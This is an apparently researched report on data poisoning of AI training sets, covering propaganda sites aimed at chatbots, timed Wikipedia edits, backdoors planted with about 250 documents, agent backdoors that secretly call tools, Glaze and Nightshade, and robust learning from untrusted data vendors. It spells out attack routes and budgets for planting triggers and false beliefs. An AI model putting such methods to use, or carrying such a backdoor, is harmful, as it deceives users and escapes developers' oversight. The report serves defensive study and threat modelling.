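People who plant content on the web may never have any contact with the developer, unlike crowdworkers and annotators, who label items the developer gives them. They publish text and wait for a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, to collect it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They can add to the training data but can rarely remove what others have written, so additive contamination usually fits them best. Their budget is harder to state because the number of documents they need may not grow with the dataset.

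### Who plants content

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. The network, also known as Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers. These figures come from *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose training data excludes the network's sites. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own.

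Bloomberg obtained leaked documents from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. The documents include a plan to influence search engines and chatbots with about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, as InternetUA reported in *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The agency also planned imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three went online before their hosting company blocked them.

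Marketers have a commercial reason to plant content on the web. A media researcher quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) said that poisoning works much like answer-engine optimisation, in which companies write online material to get AI systems to mention their brands.

Protesters want to damage AI systems or make fun of them. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code containing logic errors, according to Futurism. The Reddit group r/poison also started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known success was getting the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

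### Training data or live search

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim because its developer trained it on the planted page, or because it found the page in a web search while answering. Only the first case involves corrupted training data. A search result doesn't change the model, so the effect ends when the page disappears from the results. The rabies hoax worked through search, by fooling a feature that summarises search results. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, points out that Pravda's material could reach chatbots either way.

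Most evidence about propaganda in chatbots' answers does not separate the two. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less repetition in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. According to UTS (2025), 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. No answer cited a Pravda site when they asked one of NewsGuard's own questions, whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social (*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025).

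The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites mainly for topics with little other coverage, which researchers call data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested claims, and about 70 per cent of the answers repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites, which the report attributes to live search. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent directly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

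Together these results are good evidence that planted pages reach users through search, at least on obscure topics, but weak evidence that anyone has changed what a model learned in training. Researchers could test for a change in training by turning off web search and comparing models trained before and after the pages appeared.

### Why additive contamination fits

Someone who publishes a new page adds a document without changing anyone else's. They usually write the page before the crawl, when the training sample doesn't exist yet. They may know which sites crawlers visit and what kinds of text developers filter out, but not which documents the developer will keep. This kind of attack is close to Huber's version of additive contamination.

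The adaptive version is the safer assumption for a corpus with a public history. Developers of open models often publish their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can study the last version of the corpus before writing pages for the next. Nasty noise would overstate the attacker's power, since an ordinary publisher cannot delete other people's pages.

Comments on other people's pages are a borderline case for additive contamination. The crawler saves the comment and the article as one document, so the attacker has changed an existing example. But the article's text survives, and additive contamination still fits if the developer counts passages instead of whole documents. An attacker might conceivably remove an article from the training data by adding so much junk that a quality filter rejects the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned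 through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments designed to look natural and found that they did not significantly change a page's chance of passing the filters.

### When an attacker can replace data

An outsider can do more than add text in two situations. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied both in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, without poisoning anything themselves.

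One attack targets datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60, but could not change the captions.

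Compared with the dataset that the maintainers originally collected, the attacker has replaced an input and kept its label. Nasty noise permits this, with η limited to the share of images on domains for sale. But without the attack, a user who downloaded the dataset after the domain expired would have found no image there. For that user, the attacker has added an image rather than replaced one, so additive contamination still fits. Full replacement requires control of a site whose original images are still online.

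An attacker can replace existing Wikipedia text in training data by timing an edit to land just before the article is copied. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the English snapshot copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32 per cent of the corrections took more than an hour. A well-timed false edit could therefore often enter the snapshot, even if a volunteer reversed it soon afterwards.

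Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would work for 6.5 per cent of English articles if Wikipedia did not block the attacker or limit their edits. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. Because an edit can delete sentences as well as add them, nasty noise is the right model for the articles an attacker can reach, but it would greatly overstate the attacker's power over the rest of the web.

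Some of these attacks have become harder. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six image datasets, including LAION-400M, added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. A user who checks the hashes will reject substituted images, but also images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

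For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed visiting articles in random order or waiting before finalising each snapshot. A one-day wait would have let volunteers undo about 90 per cent of the vandalism they eventually caught, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute wait.

The reach of timed edits also depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put that share at 4.3 per cent for the language model OLMo, so timed edits could have affected up to about 0.27 per cent of the total. In the newer Dolma 3 corpus, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Timed edits to 6.5 per cent of those would affect about 0.004 per cent of the corpus, which is still more than 40,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

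| Route | What the attacker can do | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own pages | Add documents | Additive contamination |
| Comments on other people's pages | Add text to existing documents | Additive contamination, counted in passages |
| Expired domains in a list of links | Choose the content behind an existing caption | Additive contamination if the original was already offline; otherwise nasty noise |
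| Timed Wikipedia edits | Rewrite or delete text | Nasty noise, limited to the articles within reach |

### How 250 documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues tested how many planted documents a backdoor needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

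Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 already indicated noticeably garbled output.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model took no more poisoned documents than poisoning the smallest model, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much clean data. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

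In further tests, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples were about equally likely to switch, whatever the share. The model also learned the backdoor about equally well whether it was a quarter, half or almost all the way through its original training. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes several successive updates.

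The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the German backdoor work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through training. When Souly and colleagues then trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared.

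Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase could survive ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, even when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. A backdoor meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not survive, even with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. This may be because safety training directly opposes obeying harmful requests, but does not target gibberish after a phrase that is absent from the safety training data.

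### Why a share misleads

Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 per cent of the training data as their main budget. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents, over 600 times the 250 they found were enough. A developer who thought an attacker needed 0.1 per cent would greatly underestimate the danger.

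The table shows how the two ways of stating the budget diverge. The last row holds only if 250 documents would still be enough on a dataset far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot distinguish a fixed share from a fixed number. They are consistent with a fixed number. The gibberish attack clearly worked with 0.001 per cent of the data, or a million tokens, but not with 0.0001 per cent, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between the two.

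Adding clean data usually weakens the effect of a fixed number of bad examples, but it does not help much against a rare trigger. If the trigger never appears in clean text, the attacker supplies every example of what follows it, however much clean text is added. The extra text does reduce η, the fraction of bad examples, but a bound on average error does not cover inputs that contain the trigger.

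Even if the number of poisoned examples needed is fixed for each behaviour, some behaviours need many more than 250. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor that made an AI agent secretly use a software tool never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harmful agent action during pretraining on 100 billion tokens. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, the action appeared at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts. When they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 500,000 documents, this rose to 20 per cent.

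The attacker also has to publish more documents than the attack requires, because many never reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment attempted on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a corpus. Most pages did not accept comments, and filters removed many of those that did. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 random pages, or far fewer if the attacker tried only pages with comment sections.

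### Planting a false belief

Pravda publishes enough to place 250 documents in a training set. Even if only one in 10,000 of its 3.6 million articles from 2024 reached a corpus, that would be 360 articles. But a propagandist usually wants to change what a model says about a public event, and the clean data may already describe that event many times.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages that correctly describe one river as longer than another, and an attacker adds 250 that give the opposite answer. The false answer then appears in 2.4 per cent of the relevant passages, and a model that reproduced each answer as often as it appeared would give the false one about one time in 40. To make the two answers equally common, the attacker would need 10,000 passages, or 100,000 if the developer collected ten times as much data of the same kind. If the attacker's 250 documents had instead taught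 a response to a rare trigger, no other documents in the corpus would have contradicted them.

This example gives only a rough idea of the budget, because real models do not simply count passages. But it explains why the budget for a false belief should depend on how much clean text covers the topic. If only 20 passages mention an obscure local official, 20 false ones could match them. The data voids that help propaganda spread through live search may therefore be weak points in training too.

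Researchers have changed models' answers by planting training data, but their experiments do not establish the smallest amount of planted data that works. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors using 0.1 per cent of their data, or about a million tokens per claim if they divided it evenly. After fine-tuning, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One model with 7 billion parameters output the claim that Texas was smaller than California.

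Graf and colleagues found a weaker lasting effect. They planted preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.001 per cent of the largest model's data raised its preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was 53.6 per cent in the poisoned model and 51.3 per cent in an unpoisoned one. With 100 times as much poison, the preference was 71.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 54.0 per cent afterwards. The clean models had almost no preference, so a well-documented fact might be harder to overturn.

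A developer should state the budget in different units for different attackers. If the attacker is planting a rare trigger, the number of planted documents matters most. If the attacker is spreading a false belief, their estimated share of the text on that topic is a better measure. Poison Fountain is meant to cause general damage, and all the working code in the corpus dilutes its faulty code, so its share of all code is more useful. In each case, all the sites that one operator controls count as one attacker, including the 190 Pravda sites that look like 190 independent reports when they republish the same story.

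## Artists who publish poisoned images

Artists who treat their pictures with the free tools Glaze and Nightshade are attackers in the terms of corruption models, whatever their reasons. They also publish online and wait for a crawler, but they post their own work with accurate captions. The tools make small changes to the pixels, chosen to mislead image generators, that leave each picture looking almost the same as before.

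### Why artists do it

Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, lost several would-be clients on her waiting list to AI-generated images, which often resembled her own style, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. In ABC News's *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, the concept artist Karla Ortiz complained that technology companies take what artists post online and then compete with them for work.

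Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, for *Glaze*. Of these, 97 per cent expected AI mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure. More than 95 per cent of the artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those had removed some or all of it, or expected to. Over half of the artists in that 53 per cent thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. Most respondents objected above all to companies using their work without permission or payment. Professional artists circulated the survey through their own networks, so it may over-represent people who were already worried.

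Artists can ask companies not to use their work, but Nightshade's developers told MediaNama (2024) that companies can ignore opt-out lists without consequences. By publishing poisoned images, artists can keep advertising their work without offering clean training data.

### How Glaze hides a style

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. It runs each picture through a feature extractor, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its contents and style, then learns which numbers go with which words. To copy a particular artist, someone can fine-tune an already trained generator on as few as 20 of the artist's works, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor.

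Glaze interferes with this fine-tuning in three steps:

1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as that of Van Gogh.
2. It makes a private copy of the picture in the target style, with the same subject and composition.
3. It searches for a small change δ to the original picture x that brings the features of x + δ as close as possible to those of the copy, while keeping the visible difference below a limit p.

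The picture and its copy differ mainly in style, so the search uses its limited changes to alter the style. A generator fine-tuned on the treated pictures then links the artist's name to a blend of the two styles.

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge imitations made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. For four living artists, the judges rated the protection successful 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent when the pictures were untreated. The figure was still 87.2 per cent when an artist had treated only a quarter of their online work. The artist supplies everything the imitator trains on, so η, the corrupted share of the fine-tuning set, lies between 25 and 100 per cent, which is very large by the standards of corruption models.

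### How Nightshade teaches the wrong lesson

Nightshade attacks a general concept such as "dog" instead of one artist's style. It uses a generator to make a picture of an unrelated concept, such as a cat, and then adjusts a real dog picture until its features resemble the cat's. People still see a dog, and standard image classifiers still label it as one, so the caption "a dog on a lawn" passes any check that compares captions with pictures. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw something catlike when asked for a dog.

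In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the method on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million images. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already trained on hundreds of millions of images, and they trained these further on 100,000 more. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned images per concept, and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200.

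The damage spread to related concepts. With 100 poisoned images, Stable Diffusion XL failed on 85 per cent of attempts at the poisoned concept, 76 per cent for the few concepts closest to it and 69 per cent for the next closest group. It failed on about 5 per cent of attempts for almost all the other concepts tested. Poisoning "dog" therefore also damages "puppy" and "wolf". Attacking many unrelated concepts at once could spoil the generator's output for every prompt.

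A small number of poisoned images is enough because each concept has limited clean data. If 1,000 of 100,000 training images show dogs, adding 100 poisoned dog images corrupts only 0.1 per cent of the dataset but 9 per cent of the dog images. As with false beliefs planted in text, the poisoned share of the relevant examples matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. A dataset of billions of images has far more clean pictures of a concept as common as "dog", so 100 poisoned images would probably not be enough.

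### Downloads and training images

Artists had downloaded Glaze 740,000 times by June 2023. In a 2024 article for the University of Chicago's computer science department, Fu put the total at 3.75 million. Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, was released in January 2024 and passed 250,000 downloads in five days. By June 2025 the two tools had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge.

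Download counts don't measure how many artists use the tools or how many pictures they treat. An artist may download every new version, or use the web version of Glaze and download nothing. The counts also don't measure how many treated pictures reach a training set, the number that determines η. Shan and colleagues expected that crawlers would never collect most of these pictures.

Suppose artists have posted ten million treated pictures and one in a thousand ends up in a particular dataset, giving it 10,000 of them. If these were divided evenly among 100 concepts, each concept would have 100, as in the experiments. With 10,000 concepts, each would have one, and the trainer would probably notice nothing.

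### Why label noise misses these pictures

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes both tools formally. A clean example is a pair (x, y), where x is a picture and y is its caption. The artist publishes (x + δ, y), where δ is a change to the picture whose visible size is at most ε.

Every label-noise model, from random classification noise to agnostic noise, changes only the label y. An auditor who compared every caption with its picture would find no mistakes and would set the noise rate η to zero. At η = 0, all these models describe clean data, and their guarantees imply that a learner with enough data will find the right rule, but a generator trained on the poisoned images may still draw cats when asked for dogs.

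Agnostic noise is a poor fit for treated pictures, even when the model is a generator. A generator takes a caption and outputs a picture, so a treated picture might count as a wrong answer, which agnostic noise permits. But the guarantees for agnostic noise count wrong labels in classification, and a treated picture of a dog is still a correct picture of a dog. The harm comes from the features the extractor computes from it.

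A model of bounded input changes fits better, such as the clean-label version of the model Sosnin and colleagues use for their certificates. Here, the limit n on changed examples is the number of treated pictures in the dataset, and the limit ε on each change is how much visible change artists will tolerate. The limit ε is useful to a defender because a feature extractor unaffected by any change of that size would make n irrelevant. Choosing how to measure ε is difficult because the tools limit visible difference, while most proofs limit the change in each pixel.

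The alternative is additive contamination, which places no limit on what the new examples contain. Artists choose what to publish without seeing the rest of the dataset, so Huber's version is strong enough. It fits Nightshade if the people who treat their dog pictures are a random sample of those who post dog pictures, because the untreated pictures are then still representative. It doesn't fit an artist who treats everything, because no clean example of that artist's style may be left. The bounded-change model and nasty noise both allow for this, but nasty noise also allows the artist to change other people's pictures.

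### Thousands of artists with one tool

The artists who use these tools mostly don't know each other, so if each altered pictures in their own way, their effects would largely cancel. Suppose each altered dog picture shifts the generator's representation of a dog one unit away from the correct one. If 10,000 artists cause shifts in independent random directions, the average shift is about 0.01 units. If they all use a tool that shifts it towards "cat", the average is one unit, the same as if a single attacker had made all 10,000 pictures. The defender should therefore treat the tool as one oblivious attacker whose strategy stays fixed until the next release.

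Glaze users don't need to coordinate, since an imitator usually trains on one artist at a time. Glaze picks a target style at random for each new user, and works best if that user keeps the same target for all their pictures. Each Glaze user is therefore a separate attacker with a separate victim, while Nightshade users who poison the same concept have to be counted together. Shan and colleagues suggest that content owners could also coordinate on which concepts to poison. The approach is spreading beyond pictures. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorised AI training.

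Moritz Hardt and colleagues published a theory of such groups in 2023 under the name algorithmic collective action. In their model, a share α of contributors apply the same strategy to their own data, so the learner trains on a mixture of (1 − α) ordinary and α altered data. This has the same form as Huber's model with η = α, except that participants can only alter data they already have. They study how large α must be for the group to get what it wants.

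The share of contributors the group needs depends on how much ordinary data contradicts the pattern it plants. Suppose a fraction α of contributors, without giving any false labels, put a faint mark on all their landscape pictures so that a classifier will learn to label marked pictures "landscape". Landscapes make up 10 per cent of all pictures, and one ordinary picture in 100,000 already carries the mark by chance. The marked landscapes make up 0.1α of the data, which exceeds the chance marks once α is above 0.01 per cent, or one contributor in 10,000.

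Changing what a generator draws for "dog" is harder, because every ordinary dog picture in the training data counteracts the altered ones. If each picture had equal influence, a group of artists would need to supply about half of all dog pictures. Nightshade reduces the number needed by giving each altered picture more influence on training than an ordinary one.

The two tools also give artists different reasons to take part. Glaze protects the person who uses it, even if nobody else does. Nightshade works only if many people use it, and if it led to more careful scraping, artists who never used it would benefit too. Taking part has drawbacks, because the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. In the original tests, Glaze also took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, or a full day for a portfolio of 200.

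### How trainers can undo the changes

Noisy upscaling removes much of Glaze's protection with standard tools. The imitator adds random noise to a treated picture, then runs it through a model that turns noisy pictures into sharp ones, which tends to remove Glaze's changes along with the noise. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested the strongest setting of Glaze 2.0 on one cartoonist's work and found that the changes were more visible than in the previous version but protected no better against noisy upscaling. The Glaze Project acknowledged that the attack had significant results on version 1.1 and changed version 2.1 to resist it.

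Anyone can download Nightshade and treat as many pictures as they like, which provides unlimited pairs of clean and poisoned images. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns from such pairs what the added changes look like, estimates them in a new picture and subtracts them. It recognised 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. At that rate, about 200 of a million treated pictures would go undetected, enough to poison one or two concepts if they all happened to show the same thing.

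Keeping the source code secret, as Glaze's makers do, doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker only has to run the program. Using both tools on the same picture doesn't help either, because Martin and colleagues found that it made the changes easier to detect.

A trainer can also replace the feature extractor instead of altering the pictures. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion's image encoder on 100,000 pictures so that small changes to a picture no longer changed the encoder's output much. They then fine-tuned a generator on 10,000 images, some of them poisoned with Nightshade. With the original encoder, the attack worked even when only a small share of the images was poisoned. With the new encoder, the generator resisted the attack at every share tested. It also resisted changes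 almost twice as large as those the encoder had trained on.

The same encoder weakened Glaze, but less completely. Lee and colleagues edited protected and unprotected copies of the same pictures and compared the results using a standard distance, where lower means more alike. The new encoder reduced the distance from 86.4 to 57.3 for Glaze and from 221.1 to 68.4 for PhotoGuard, a tool designed to prevent editing. Glaze is designed to prevent style mimicry through fine-tuning, which this test did not measure.

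Imitators who fine-tune a generator can weaken the poison by changing how they train. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a generator one new word. They compressed the pictures, trained only on heavily noised versions, where the poison has little effect, and ignored everything outside the object of interest. Together, these steps brought results against six kinds of poison up to the level of training on clean pictures, which compression alone did not do.

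### Time favours the trainer

An artist has to choose the change to a picture before posting it, but a trainer can save the file until there is a better way to remove the change. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out that the defender gets only one chance, because nothing can protect the picture again once someone has removed the change. An artist can replace the copy on their own website with one treated by Glaze 2.2, the current version, but can't replace the copies that crawlers have already saved.

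The makers of both tools accept this. The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will protect artists until laws and regulations catch up. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reports that Nightshade's developers say they want to make unlicensed data more expensive, so that companies find it worthwhile to pay for licences. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, compared using Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop people stealing it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

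Whether poisoning raises a trainer's costs enough to make licensing cheaper depends on which countermeasure works. Cleaning every picture separately costs more as the dataset grows, but a new encoder is a single expense. If it cost $10,000 to prepare and the trainer then used 100 million scraped pictures, it would add a hundredth of a cent to each, which is probably too little. The tools are more likely to deter a hobbyist who wants to copy one artist and won't bother with an extra step.

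A detector could still give artists part of what they want if a company uses it to discard treated pictures instead of cleaning them. The treatment then works as an opt-out that the company has its own reasons to respect. Companies that train only on licensed work face little risk from these artists, so the trainer can reduce η by asking permission, which wouldn't work with most attackers.

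## Compromised data vendors: learning from untrusted batches

A company that buys training data usually deals with a few vendors, each of which delivers batches of thousands of rows. An attacker who controls one vendor can corrupt everything that vendor delivers, but nothing else. The untrusted-batches model describes this situation and gives much stronger guarantees than models in which the same number of bad rows could be anywhere. However, most of its results require many vendors whose honest data is similar.

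### How a vendor goes bad

A buyer can receive bad data from a vendor in at least four ways:

- An outsider breaks into the vendor's systems and changes the data.
- An employee with access to the finished dataset changes it.
- The vendor commits fraud, for example by inventing records.
- The vendor or its workers sell machine-made text or labels as human work.

A breach at a data vendor doesn't corrupt the data if the intruder only copies it. Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach in spring 2026 that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The intruders got in through a malicious update to LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*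 (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

These reports describe data being stolen, not altered. The theft could still help a later attacker, because anyone who has read the training data can plan an adaptive attack. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's rivals have also criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. That dispute is about who may buy the data, and Mercor's head denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

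An attacker who steals files containing passwords or keys may be able to use them to alter other files. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. A key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Unredacted credentials in those records led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace. Fireworks is not a data vendor and the tampering affected software, but the same route could let an intruder change a training set.

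Machine-made work can also enter a delivery without the vendor's approval, because some annotators secretly use AI.

### Why rows from one vendor are not independent

Suppose a buyer takes 10,000 labelled emails from each of five vendors, and each vendor has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. Malicious noise with a rate of 10 per cent corrupts each row independently, so under that model between 9.7 and 10.3 per cent of the 50,000 rows should be bad. But with these vendors there is a 59 per cent chance that no rows are bad, a 33 per cent chance that a fifth are, and an 8 per cent chance that two fifths or more are. A guarantee that holds only up to about 10 per cent corruption therefore does not apply 41 per cent of the time.

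Nasty noise does not assume independence, so it covers one hostile vendor in five if the buyer sets the noise rate to 20 per cent. ERM then guarantees only that the true error is at most 40 per cent. This guarantee is weak because nasty noise leaves out the buyer's knowledge of which vendor supplied each row.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that a learner needs to know which rows came from the same vendor. If it merges the five deliveries, one hostile vendor can force an error above 3.1 per cent with a probability of more than one in 20, however many rows the vendors deliver. A learner that keeps the deliveries separate can get arbitrarily close to the error of the best rule in the class, provided the deliveries are large enough and the honest vendors all sample from the same distribution.

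### The untrusted-batches model

Qiao and Valiant (2017) introduced the model in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* with the example of a phone keyboard that learns corrections from millions of users. No single user types enough to teach it much, and some users may coordinate to plant an embarrassing suggestion.

In their model, each source supplies a batch of at least k samples. At most a share ε of the sources are hostile, and these can submit anything, even after seeing all the honest batches. Every other source draws its samples independently from a distribution within total variation distance η of the target distribution p. Here η limits honest variation and is not a noise rate. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If half of all mail is spam but a vendor's customers receive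 52 per cent spam, the vendor's label distribution is 0.02 from the target.

The learner has to estimate p, and Qiao and Valiant proved that the lowest achievable error is of order

η + ε/√k.

If the honest sources are identical (η = 0), a tenth of all sources are hostile (ε = 0.1) and each source provides 1,000 samples, the error is about 0.003, ignoring constants. If the learner did not know which samples came from the same source, the error would be of order 0.1.

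Large batches make dishonest sources easier to detect. If half of all mail is spam, an honest batch of 1,000 emails will contain about 500 spam emails, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. A hostile source that reports 1,000 spam emails is easy to spot. To avoid detection, it has to stay within a few multiples of the normal sampling variation, which is about 1.6 percentage points. If a tenth of the sources exaggerate by 1.6 points, they move the overall average by only 0.16 points. But if each source supplied a single email, that same tenth could all report spam and move the average by 5 points, and no individual report would look unusual.

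The same reasoning explains why the error cannot be lower. If two possible distributions differ by a small amount α, batches of k samples from them differ by about α√k. An attacker who controls a share ε of the batches can hide a difference of about ε between the two collections, so the learner cannot tell the distributions apart when α is below about ε/√k. Adding sources does not remove this limit, but making every batch 100 times larger lowers it by a factor of ten.

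Neither step reduces the η term. If honest sources can differ from the target by 2 percentage points, the error in the example is of order 0.023, and nearly all of it comes from honest variation.

### Algorithms that run in reasonable time

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm estimates the probability of every possible set of outcomes, which means about a billion sets for 30 outcomes. Their proof also holds only if fewer than one source in 900 is hostile.

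Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with nearly the best possible error, and proved that it works with up to 40 per cent hostile batches. It repeatedly finds a set of outcomes on which the batches disagree too much, then removes suspicious batches:

1. Calculate the share of each batch that falls in the set, such as the share of emails marked as spam.
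2. Take the median of these shares.
3. Give a batch a corruption score of zero if its share is close to the median, and the squared difference otherwise.
4. Delete batches at random, with a probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low.

Each deleted batch has at least a 95 per cent chance of being hostile. Honest batches rarely score above zero, and a hostile batch that scores zero can distort the average only slightly.

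In simulations with up to 49 per cent hostile batches, the algorithm ran in a fraction of a second and did nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were hostile. The proven bound is much weaker because its constant is 100. For ε = 0.1 and k = 1,000, it allows a total variation error of about 0.24, so the figure of 0.003 only describes how the error scales, and a buyer could not put it in a contract as a guarantee.

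In *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) look for a large group of batches whose averages vary no more than honest sampling would explain. Searching for it directly could take far too long, so they use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard system of polynomial equations with an easier problem. The user can choose a faster version with a larger error, and in the example the fastest version has an error of order 0.011 instead of 0.003.

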